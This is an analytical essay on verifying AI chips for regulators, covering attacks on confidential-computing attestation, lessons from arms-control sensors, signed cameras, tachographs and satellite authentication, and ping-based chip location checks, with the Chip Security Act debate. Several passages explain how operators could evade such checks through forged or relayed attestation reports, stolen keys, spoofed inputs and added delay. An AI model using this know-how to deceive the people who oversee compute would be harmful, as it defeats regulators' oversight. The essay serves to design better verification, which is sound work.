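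In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used a key stolen from an Intel processor to carry out a relay attack on NVIDIA's attestation. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, and passed the check while running AI workloads with no protection. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU.

### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' promises

Intel replied that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. In a statement quoted in Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), NVIDIA said that physical controls, in addition to protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

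There is a decent case for this position. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection of memory would make servers significantly more expensive to run. Early versions of SGX used stronger encryption, but they had to protect no more than 256 megabytes, while a modern server may need to encrypt terabytes. The big cloud companies also guard their buildings well, and these attacks require physical access to the machine.

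Buyers may not know what protection they are getting. Goodin found that NVIDIA claimed its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that more than a dozen other organisations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances. HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised to see Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Moore's description is about right for an AI regulator, but it overstates things for a customer of a large cloud company, whose main worry may be a hacked host or a curious administrator.

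Manufacturers sometimes fix attacks that they don't promise to protect against. In August 2026 AMD disclosed an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor behind SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) places the attack outside the threat model but provides firmware updates as an extra layer of defence. AMD had also released a fix for BadRAM, perhaps because on some machines an attacker could carry it out through software alone.

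Memory encryption is harder to repair. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors through a microcode update, the usual way of correcting a processor after sale. In its April 2026 paper on memory protection, Intel rates confidentiality as partly protected against physical attack in both operating modes, and integrity as partly protected in only one. Neither mode stops an attacker from restoring an old copy of the memory's contents. Intel suggests that programmers mix changing random values into sensitive data, which improves protection but requires extra storage. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a real fix requires a change to the hardware.

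### Why a GPU's report depends on the processor

A confidential GPU works with a protected virtual machine that holds the code and data before they reach the GPU and has the privileges needed to configure it. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of this virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on clusters, calls the central processor the "trust anchor" for attestation.

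Suppose Halden sends the Inspectorate a processor's report on the approved virtual machine, together with a GPU's report on itself. The Inspectorate wants to conclude that the approved program ran on that GPU, but neither report contains that claim. The Inspectorate has to trust that the program challenged the GPU attached to its own machine and passed on that GPU's reply. Its only evidence that the program was the approved one is the processor's report.

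If the processor's report is forged, nothing links it to the GPU's report. The GPU's report can still be genuine and contain the right nonce, because a real GPU somewhere signed it. Goodin says this weakness exists because NVIDIA's reports are not bound to the virtual machine that a GPU serves. The TEE.fail researchers used a borrowed report and remarked that they did not even own a GPU.

The GPU's report remains good evidence of its own identity and firmware, so a regulator that only wants to match keys against a register is little affected. But evidence of what a GPU computed depends on the processor, so a regulator that wants to know this loses nearly all its assurance. Most proposals for checking training need that evidence.

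Some 2026 designs tie the GPU's attestation report to the processor's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report inside the processor's, so that one signature covers both. This makes it much harder to move a protected machine to other hardware or to reuse old evidence. But that signature is made with the processor's key, so anyone who has stolen the key can sign a false combination of reports.

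Asad and Grunseid describe another safeguard on Blackwell systems, where the GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the attestation chain passes its checks. This keeps a customer's data away from unverified hardware, but it helps a regulator less.

NVIDIA could strengthen the link by having the GPU sign the identity of the virtual machine it serves, so that a borrowed report would name the wrong virtual machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) explores using a fingerprint of a GPU's memory delays to recognise it without the manufacturer's help. Even with better identification of the GPU, the processor's signature would still be the only evidence that the virtual machine was protected.

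### When the owner holds the machine

According to the blockchain research company Flashbots, an attestation report looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or in a garage. Since the 2025 attacks, services that rely on TEEs have begun to check where the machine is and who looks after it. Chuang and colleagues report that some now require proof that the hardware is in a secure cloud, or accept only processors on a list of known machines. Secret Network stopped admitting new machines and kept a list of trusted ones. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes binding a protected virtual machine to the TPM of the server that hosts it, and *TEE Anchor* adds an endorsement from the organisation responsible for the machine.

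These lists can work well against outsiders, because an attacker with a compromised machine at home gains little if no user's phone will accept that machine. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp has protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from an AMD processor.

An AI regulator cannot use a list in this way, because it needs reports from the machines it distrusts. If the Inspectorate leaves Halden's servers off the list, it learns nothing about them, but if it includes them, it is accepting reports from processors that Halden can open. Halden guards the building itself, so its endorsement doesn't help either. The published attack costs under $1,000, which would not deter a company that owns 10,000 GPUs, let alone a government.

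The Inspectorate should still ask for the reports. They would expose an operator who altered only software, and they would force a determined one to tamper with hardware, which requires staff who might talk and may leave marks an inspector can find. But on current server processors, a valid report from a machine in the suspect's sole possession is weak evidence of what that machine ran. Stronger evidence would require someone other than Halden to guard the hardware, or an enclosure that destroys its keys when anyone opens it. Parno noted in 2008 that secure coprocessors such as IBM's 4758 already existed, but that most computers lacked them because of the cost.

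## Sensors that sign false readings

Arms-control engineers were building enclosures of that kind by the 1980s because they needed trustworthy readings from instruments left unattended on a rival's territory. Even when the key is protected, whoever controls a sensor's surroundings can still influence what it measures. Makers of cameras, truck recorders and satellite receivers have since faced the same problem.

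### Listening for nuclear tests

A treaty that bans or limits underground nuclear tests depends on seismometers, which record the shaking of the ground. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), detecting small or deliberately muffled explosions requires stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart, so for a country as large as the Soviet Union, some must be inside its borders. The host country could then tamper with the instruments meant to monitor it.

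Gustavus Simmons, who ran cryptography at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on how such a host and a foreign monitor could both trust the data. His *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) presents a complete solution to the cryptographic part, which chains together two or more authentication channels. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties collude. The host can read everything the instrument sends, and an outside arbiter can confirm that the data are authentic. But Simmons assumed the input premise, that a sound system for acquiring the data already existed, and dealt only with later forgery, modification or retransmission.

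Other engineers protected the input by burying the sensors. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) describes sensors in a steel tube, lowered into a drill hole that the installers then backfilled with concrete. The assembly is so solid that the seismometers will probably detect any attempt to disturb them, and random inspections add another check. In Sandia's 1989 design, the authentication circuits were down the hole near the seismometers and destroyed their keys if anyone tried to raise the assembly. The host therefore had no exposed cable on which to substitute a false signal before it was signed.

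Each side also had to worry about the other's role in making the equipment. Anderson explains that a country could disown an incriminating record by claiming that the official responsible for the key had defected. The designers therefore had the package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. To guard against hidden functions, one side could build several packages and let the other dismantle a sample. If one of ten packages has a hidden function and the other side dismantles nine at random, there is a 10 per cent chance that the remaining package, the one buried, is the one with the hidden function.

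The host also had reason to fear that a sensor signing true readings would leak other information. Under the Carter administration, the United States considered shuffling 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, with a Soviet sensor in each silo to sign a single bit, "missile" or "no missile". Ten extra bits hidden in the signature would have been enough to identify the silo, since 2^10 is 1,024, and cryptographers found that some signature schemes could hide that many. The plan was dropped for other arrangements. An AI company asked to host a regulator's sensor would have a similar worry about its trade secrets.

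A muffled explosion, the seismic counterpart of workload disguise, defeats the monitor in a different way, because the seismometer accurately records weak shaking. Seismic recordings are hard to interpret even when nobody disguises the explosion. One theory predicted that explosions would stand out from earthquakes at high frequencies. Sandia checked this by comparing recordings of a nuclear test and an earthquake of about the same magnitude, made at a station in Nelson, Nevada. Both events were 180 kilometres from the station and 20 kilometres from each other. Above 20 hertz, only the earthquake rose above the background noise, the opposite of what the theory predicted. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban* (1985) treats the remaining risk as a matter for each nation's political and military judgement.

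The modern test-ban network supplements signatures with other checks. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) called for tamper protection around the sensors as well as public-key authentication. By 2014 the network had what Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) calls a two-factor approach. Stations sign their data and report whether anyone has opened the vault. Analysts also watch each station for sudden changes in background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. Stations in other countries could still detect a large explosion that a host tried to hide, and the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* counts 307 working facilities out of a planned 321. Comparing stations probably helps least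 with the smallest explosions, which may be visible at only one. The treaty would allow on-site inspections to settle such cases if it entered into force, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) judges that it is not on track to do so.

### Cameras that inspectors leave behind

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more access. States declare their nuclear material and agency inspectors visit the sites, but inspectors can't watch a fuel pond all year, so cameras and seals monitor it between visits. In the late 1980s, according to Sandia, the agency had more than 200 twin film cameras in use, each taking about 7,000 pictures over three months, one every 20 minutes. The video system that replaced them authenticated the signal between the camera and the recorder.

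David Skogmo of Sandia designed a tougher container for a security camera because the link between the camera and its authenticator was the weak point. *TRACE* (Skogmo, 1989) explains that if an adversary can insert a false signal ahead of the authenticator, "it becomes the authenticated signal and the camera is defeated". Skogmo put both devices inside one cylinder, wrapped it in optical fibre and closed the ends with stressed glass. The glass had random patterns, which the makers photographed before assembly. Breaking in would trip an alarm and leave marks that an inspector could find later.

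Skogmo also assumed that the adversary could rebuild the entire device afterwards. The monitor therefore stores a secret number, which the container erases when it detects an intrusion, so even a perfect replica would lack the number. The number is held in memory that needs constant refreshing, so destroying the processor also destroys the number. The data sheet called for a refresh every four milliseconds, but in tests the chips held their contents for as long as a minute. The team irradiated them with neutrons until the retention time fell to about three seconds. How far an enclosure can be trusted to destroy its keys depends on this sort of testing.

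These measures protect the path from the lens to the signature, but not the scene in front of the lens. The agency's seals help there because they fasten the object itself. Sandia developed one for spent fuel that carries a unique ultrasonic pattern, and removing the seal destroys the pattern. An inspector can therefore check, without relying on the camera, that an assembly is the same one as before and that nobody has opened it. Skogmo recommended placing containers within view of one another so that operators could assess alarms. The overlap should also make it harder to stage a scene for one camera without appearing on another.

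More recent Sandia sensors keep the same principles. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes devices that sign every message at the source, inside an enclosure that destroys the private key if it detects tampering. The devices also number their messages in sequence, so a monitor that receives messages 40, 41 and 43 can tell that one is missing, which signatures alone would not show. How to tell whether a returned sensor can still be trusted remains a research problem. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists papers from December 2025 and January 2026 on tests for tampering in sensors and radiation detectors.

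### Cameras in the photographer's hands

The problem is harder in news photography, because the person under suspicion may own the camera. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera attach a signed record of origin to each picture. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that made the Z6III its first product to support its C2PA service. The company aimed the service mainly at media organisations and others who need a high level of trust.

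The scheme depended on the camera signing only pictures it had taken itself. Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon showed that a genuine camera with a genuine key and firmware would also sign other pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after the release, according to its email to customers, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* (2025). It suspended the service and promised a fix, then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. According to PetaPixel, the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates, so it did not affect cameras that already had one. Revocation works only if whoever checks a picture consults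 the list of cancelled certificates, and heise online's *Photo news* found that other checking sites went on accepting the false images.

Revocation also affected honest photographers, because nothing in a signature distinguished their pictures from Horshack's. A trusted timestamp can reduce this damage by showing which pictures came before a flaw appeared. Canon (2026) includes such timestamps in the C2PA system that it began rolling out in May 2026. Timestamps would have helped little with the Z6III, because the flaw seems to have been present from the start of the service.

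Better firmware can stop a camera from signing pictures it did not take, but it cannot establish that a street protest in front of the lens was spontaneous. To check that, an editor still needs another photographer's pictures or a reporter who was there.

### A second witness in the truck

European rules limit lorry drivers' hours, which are recorded by a sealed device called a tachograph. Lorry owners have a commercial reason to falsify these records. The digital tachograph has been in service since 1 May 2006, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016). It protects its records well, but it relied on a motion sensor to detect whether the lorry was moving, so a false reading from the sensor could produce a secure record of a rest that never happened.

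The Commission's Joint Research Centre reported on such attacks. In response, Regulation 1266/2009 (EUR-Lex) called for protecting the link between the moving parts and the sensor, and for corroborating the movement data with additional, independent sources. The next-generation "smart" tachograph must compare the motion sensor's readings with those of a satellite receiver, and manufacturers may add other sources. It can also send data by radio to roadside officers, which helps them decide which lorries to stop (recitals, EU Monitor).

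Comparing two sources can expose a false reading even when the officer doesn't know how it was faked. If a lorry's motion sensor reports that it is parked while its satellite receiver shows it crossing Belgium at 80 kilometres an hour, one of them is wrong, and the officer can investigate. The comparison fails only if someone misleads both sources consistently. This is harder than misleading one, but the satellite receiver is also in the lorry, so the owner has access to both.

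### Genuine satellite signals, late or elsewhere

Civilian satellite navigation signals used to carry no proof of origin. Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, now offers this proof free of charge through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025) dates its operational start to 24 July 2025. The European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025) shows why this was needed, citing 2,732 cases of jamming and spoofing that Poland reported in January 2025.

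The satellite broadcasts its data with a short tag computed from a secret key, and about 30 seconds later it publishes the key. A receiver that has kept the data and the tag can then recompute the tag and compare. Anyone can forge a tag once the key is public, but by then the receiver should accept only tags made with a later key. The keys form a chain, roughly

k₁ = H(k₂), k₂ = H(k₃), and so on,

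where H is a hash function. The satellites release k₁ first. A receiver can check each new key by hashing it back to one it already trusts, while a forger cannot run the hash in the other direction to find the next key.

All of this depends on the receiver knowing roughly what time it is, and early TEEs had the same clock problem. *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025) states that the receiver needs an outside time source accurate to between 30 and 300 seconds. Without one, the whole stream could be a replay containing false data.

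Position requires much finer timing. The receiver estimates its distance from each satellite as

distance = speed of light × (time of arrival − time of sending).

A signal that arrives one microsecond late makes the satellite seem 300 metres farther away. Authentication covers the contents of the message, including the time of sending, but the receiver has to measure the time of arrival. A clock accurate to within 30 seconds can't reveal a delay of microseconds. Authentication also doesn't show that the message came directly from the satellite. Engineers call rebroadcasting genuine signals meaconing, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA Info Note* counts it as a kind of spoofing.

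OSNMA, Galileo's service for authenticating navigation messages, makes its signals harder to spoof. EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service, says in *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* that it makes the signals unpredictable and so harder to replay. But *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) reports successful replay and forgery against a commercial receiver. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA SDD v1.0* offers no service guarantee and restricts the service to purposes that do not affect human safety.

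OSNMA is also designed for receivers whose owners want to know their true position. A ship's captain who suspects interference can check the radar or look out of the window. If Halden Compute wanted a GPU to appear to be in Rotterdam, it would control the aerial, the cable and the building, and would ignore every warning an honest captain would act on. Location checks that time the chip's own replies at least don't rely on the aerial.

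### What carries over to AI chips

The most promising idea to borrow is a second source of information. The Chip Inspectorate could compare Halden's signed activity readings with the electricity the hall draws, measured by a meter that Halden does not own. The test-ban network has an advantage over the Inspectorate because an explosion shakes the ground far beyond the host's territory, whereas a training run leaves its traces mostly as power, heat and network traffic, inside or next to Halden's own building. The second sensor will therefore usually have to be on the premises of the party being inspected, as it is in the lorry.

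Sealed siting carries over less well. A seismometer only takes measurements, and Sandia's station used 150 watts and ran for about a year on two tanks of propane, so the host had little reason to touch it. A GPU server can't be set in concrete, because it draws kilowatts, needs cooling and repairs, and processes the host's data. The Inspectorate could more easily seal a small sensor beside the servers, or sign readings at the point of measurement and number them in sequence, as Brotz's devices do, so that Halden could not omit readings from busy hours undetected. An IAEA-style seal on the thing being measured has no obvious equivalent, because a computation is not a physical object that can be sealed, as a fuel assembly is.

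Inspection by sample would cope with the numbers. If Halden had altered the wiring around a fraction p of its GPUs, an inspector who examined n at random would miss every altered one with a probability of about

(1 − p)^n.

If 100 of 10,000 GPUs have been altered, a random sample of 50 would miss them all about 60 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5 per cent of the time. A few inspectors could manage to examine 300 GPUs, but they would catch only alterations that leave evidence. An operator could delete software that halves the readings before the inspection begins, which is why arms-control inspectors prefer to arrive without notice.

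Revoking certificates would hurt the regulator more than it hurt Nikon. If someone found a way to make a whole generation of GPUs sign readings that were not their own, the manufacturer could cancel the certificates, but the Inspectorate would then have no signed readings from any operator with those chips, honest or not, until a fix arrived. Photographers could go back to sending unsigned pictures to editors who knew them, while the Inspectorate would have to go back to asking Halden for its figures.

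## Verifying where a chip is

The most promising method of locating AI chips relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. The verifier sends the chip a challenge and times the reply on its own clock, and a fast enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. Halden can feed a satellite receiver false signals or give a chip a false file, but it cannot make a reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Because the method does not rely on the operator to report the chip's location, it is much less vulnerable to input spoofing.

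*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares timing with two more familiar methods. A device can work out its position from satellites, usually to within 3 to 100 metres, or from nearby phone masts and wifi routers, to within about 50 to 500 metres in most cities. Timing is far less accurate, with errors of 10 to 1,000 kilometres. IAPS still prefers it when a chip's owner has a motive to cheat, because people have for years falsified the signals the other methods rely on. Satellite signals also may not reach the inside of a data centre, and timing probably needs no new hardware. Export-control officers mostly want to know which country a chip is in, and timing is often accurate enough for that.

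### Timing a signed reply

The verifier needs landmarks, which are servers in known places. A landmark sends the GPU a nonce, which the GPU signs with its own key and sends back. The landmark records when it sent the nonce and when the reply arrived, and the verifier checks the signature against its register of chip keys.

Call the total time T and the least time in which the chip could produce its signature p, both in milliseconds. The message spent at most T − p travelling, half of it in each direction. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If v is that speed, the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is

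d = v(T − p)/2.

Suppose the Chip Inspectorate has a landmark in Rotterdam, where Halden says it keeps the GPU registered under key 4417. The reply takes 10 milliseconds, and no such GPU can sign in less than 2. That leaves at most 8 milliseconds for the round trip, so at 200 kilometres per millisecond the GPU is within 200 × 8/2 = 800 kilometres of the landmark. It could be in Rotterdam, Paris or Berlin, but not in China or even Kaliningrad, the nearest part of Russia, which is about 1,100 kilometres away.

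The GPU is probably much closer than 800 kilometres, because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. IAPS traced a message that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 kilometres apart. Detours and queues increase T and make the chip seem farther away than it is, so the upper bound on its distance still holds.

A careless choice of v or p can make the bound wrong. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a verifier should use that figure to get a limit that nobody can beat. The same 10-millisecond reply then gives 1,200 kilometres, and the Inspectorate can no longer rule out Kaliningrad. For p, the verifier should subtract only the time that even the fastest chip would need. If the Inspectorate assumes 2 milliseconds and the GPU can sign in 1, the bound is 100 kilometres too small. Subtracting nothing is always safe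 and gives 1,000 kilometres in the fibre example. The IAPS formula subtracts nothing for processing and multiplies the one-way travel time by 200.

The method therefore suits only chips that sign quickly and predictably. The TPMs that Parno considered were far too slow, taking half a second to sign. In that time, a message in fibre could travel 50,000 kilometres and back, so unless the verifier knows very precisely how long the chip spent signing, the bound doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth.

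It also matters whose clock the verifier uses. In a one-way version, the chip writes the time into its message and the landmark subtracts that from the time of arrival. The result then depends on the chip's clock, which the operator may be able to influence. In a round trip, the landmark uses its own clock to time both when it sends its message and when it receives the chip's reply.

### Why delay cannot bring a chip closer

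Halden owns the cables and routers in its building and can hold up the nonce or the reply for as long as it likes. If it adds x milliseconds, the bound becomes

v(T + x − p)/2 = d + vx/2.

If Halden delays its GPU's reply by four milliseconds, the Inspectorate's upper limit on the GPU's distance rises from 800 kilometres to 1,200. The limit is still correct but less useful, and the delay only makes the GPU look more suspicious.

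Suppose GPU 4417 is really in Shanghai, about 9,000 kilometres from Rotterdam. The fastest possible reply through fibre takes 92 milliseconds, and even a signal in a vacuum would take 62. Halden would have to cut this to 10 milliseconds, but it can only add delay. Using a machine in Rotterdam to forward the nonce to the real GPU fails for the same reason, because the signature still has to travel back from Shanghai.

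This protection applies to an upper bound, but not to a best guess. Some systems estimate a device's position by comparing its reply times with typical internet times. An owner can distort those estimates by adding delay or by using private lines that are faster than the public internet. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which added delay moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres, usually without detection. IAPS therefore suggests a hard time limit for anti-smuggling checks. A chip that replies after the limit has not shown that it is outside a restricted country. For Rotterdam and Kaliningrad, at fibre speed, the limit would be 2 × 1,100/200 + 2 = 13 milliseconds.

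The time limit is shorter near a restricted country. Seoul is about 600 kilometres from Qingdao in China, so a GPU in Seoul would have to reply to a local landmark within 8 milliseconds. IAPS estimates that North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would each need only several landmarks, but that parts of East and South-East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each big city or subregion.

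Many chips that are where their owners say they are would miss these limits, because internet reply times are a poor guide to distance. In the ping data that IAPS used, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far. A reply after 356 milliseconds gives a bound of more than 35,000 kilometres, which rules out nowhere on Earth, since no two places are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart. After experimenting with real reply times, IAPS thought chips close to a landmark might fail the strictest version of the test more than half the time.

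Flagging every GPU that replies too slowly would produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose an exporter has sold 10,000 GPUs abroad, smugglers have taken 100 of them, and half of the other 9,900 reply too slowly. The verifier gets 4,950 false alarms and 100 alarms from smuggled GPUs, so about one alarm in 50 is real. Using landmarks closer to the GPUs should remove most of the false alarms. Since all the GPUs in a data hall share a connection, repairing it might clear a thousand false alarms at once.

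The location test usually won't show that a smuggled chip is in China. It can confirm the location only of chips that reply quickly, and any other chip is unaccounted for. The owner can say that the chip is broken, in storage or on a bad connection. IAPS treats a failure to reply, or a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time, as suspicious, but someone still has to go and ask to see the chip.

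### The key, the register and the landmarks

The bound applies to whatever device signed the nonce, so the Inspectorate can apply it to GPU 4417 only if the key is still inside that GPU. If Halden had extracted the key, any computer with a copy could answer, and the reply time would not limit where the GPU could be. The TEE.fail attack extracted keys from Intel processors but not from an NVIDIA GPU, so it would be safer to sign the reply with the GPU's own key than with the processor's.

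The register also has to be correct. If the seller recorded the wrong key for Halden's GPU, a ping will locate someone else's chip even if it works perfectly. An unregistered GPU never receives a ping.

The landmarks must be trustworthy because they do the timing, and an attacker who controls one can make it report any time they choose. IAPS cites research in which false reports from a third of the landmarks moved an estimated position by about 700 kilometres. A simple upper bound on distance may be more fragile, since a single compromised landmark could be enough to verify a false location. Placing landmarks close to the chips reduces false alarms, but it may also put them within reach of the people with the most reason to tamper with them.

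Cryptographers began studying the underlying problem long before anyone wanted to locate GPUs. In *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993), Stefan Brands and David Chaum asked how a computer controlling a door could be sure that the person identifying themselves was no more than a few metres away. Their protocol limits the possible distance by timing how quickly a reply arrives. Light covers three metres in 10 nanoseconds and computing a signature takes far longer, so they kept slow computations such as signing out of the timed exchange.

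In their protocol, the person's device first chooses k secret bits and commits to them, which fixes the bits without revealing them. The verifier then sends k random bits, one at a time. The device answers each immediately by combining it with the next secret bit, and the verifier times every answer. At the end the device reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange. A distant device could get its answers there in time only by sending them before it had seen the questions. It would have to guess every bit correctly, and the chance of that is

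(1/2)^k,

or less than one in a million for 20 bits. The nonce does the same job in a ping, because a GPU cannot sign a number it hasn't received. Timing the entire signature, as a ping does, is much cruder than timing single bits. But over hundreds of kilometres of internet, the network probably adds more uncertainty than the signature does.

Brands and Chaum's protocol does not stop a dishonest device owner from helping an accomplice who is near the verifier. In *Position Based Cryptography* (2009), Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky considered devices that have no secret key and whose only credential is their position. They proved that, in the standard model, no protocol can verify such a device's position securely against colluding devices, however many landmarks it uses. An honest device can base its answers only on the messages that reach it. Colluders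 around the claimed position can receive the same messages, share them and produce the same answers on time, even though none of them is at that position. The researchers could restore security only by also assuming a limit on how much of the incoming data the colluders can store.

The theorem does not rule out location checks for AI chips, because it applies to colluders who know everything the honest device knows. Halden's accomplices can forward a nonce, but they can't sign it without the GPU's key. If the key leaks, the theorem does apply, and adding landmarks or improving clocks will not fix the check.

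*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising each GPU by its hardware fingerprint, the small physical differences that distinguish it from other chips of the same model, instead of relying on a key that someone with physical access might extract. In small-scale tests, Tee and Happel recognised GPUs they had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Alpay and Alpay's work on memory delays has a similar aim.

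That is a promising start, but small tests can't rule out rare mistakes. A method that makes no errors in 100 trials could still have a true error rate of about 3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 errors in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs. A fingerprint also has to stay the same as a chip ages and its temperature changes. The verifier receives the fingerprint from a machine that the operator runs, so it needs a way to tell a fresh measurement from a recording. A key solves that problem by signing a nonce. I expect fingerprints to work best as a second check on the key.

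### Leads for inspectors

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It conceded that timing would not reliably locate every chip whose owner had the skill and money to resist. It expected the system to deter companies that fear being caught, and probably also better-funded ones that still want to stay hidden. It thought a government that doesn't mind being caught would at least face higher costs and might make mistakes. IAPS compared the system to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

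*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar conclusion with more reservations. It judges methods by how accurate, secure and easy to repeat they are, and by whether a regulator can verify the result. It ranks pings and physical inspections highest, above other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and schemes in which owners mail their chips to an inspector. Pings are cheaper than visits and scale better, so CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up its leads.

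CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than the earlier estimate. It also argues that the shortcomings of location checks limit their net value and have received too little attention. It still expects the checks to help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. That seems the right standard to judge them by, because a lead can be wrong quite often and still be useful, as long as nobody treats it as proof.

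Leads would be very useful to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained, while the smuggling routes run through many companies and countries. If 200 GPUs sold through one dealer all stopped responding in the same month, the bureau's officers would know where to start.

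CSET also recommends that one body keep track of where each chip is meant to be and check that it is there, even after the chip has changed hands several times. Otherwise the record could be lost each time the chip gets a new owner. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a certified third party operate the landmarks. This deals with part of the honest-landmark assumption, since neither the chip's seller nor its owner would do the timing.

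Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale. That objection is weaker against occasional pings, which don't require continuous tracking, but the point about users is strong.

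Remote use is already common. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely from China together probably make up almost half of the country's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, spent at least $4.6 billion on NVIDIA servers to rent to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. It is also suspected of smuggling. Pings could help find any servers moved to China, but those that stayed in South-East Asia would pass every location test while Chinese customers used them over the internet.

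### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been debating location checks for chips since May 2025. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, planned a bill giving the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring such checks. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May, and Foster and three colleagues from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Cotton's bill called for "a location verification mechanism on export-controlled advanced chips".

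The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for diversion, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible on the day the Act takes effect. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's premises count. The department would choose among these options, which include pings.

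Another option is a company attestation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is a company's statement about where its chips are, and is unrelated to hardware attestation. If the department settled for it, the regulator would again have to rely on Halden's word.

Rehman, who has no legal background, also found a weakness in the audits: "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knows the date can put things in order first. It is odd that the bill leaves this problem open, since nuclear inspectors have dealt with it for decades. The bill's flexibility about methods is easier to defend. CSET also recommends letting companies try different methods at first, then having the Bureau of Industry and Security decide after a testing period whether to require particular ones.

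*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that a draft of the bill did not specify how to verify location if someone had compromised a trusted execution environment, or what penalty to impose on users who falsify telemetry. Without a verification method for that case, officials might keep accepting signatures from a type of chip whose keys had leaked.

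### What "infeasible" means

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups also wanted proof that the technology works at global scale before any law required it. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it. The center also says that prototypes already run on H100s and that NVIDIA has described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop".

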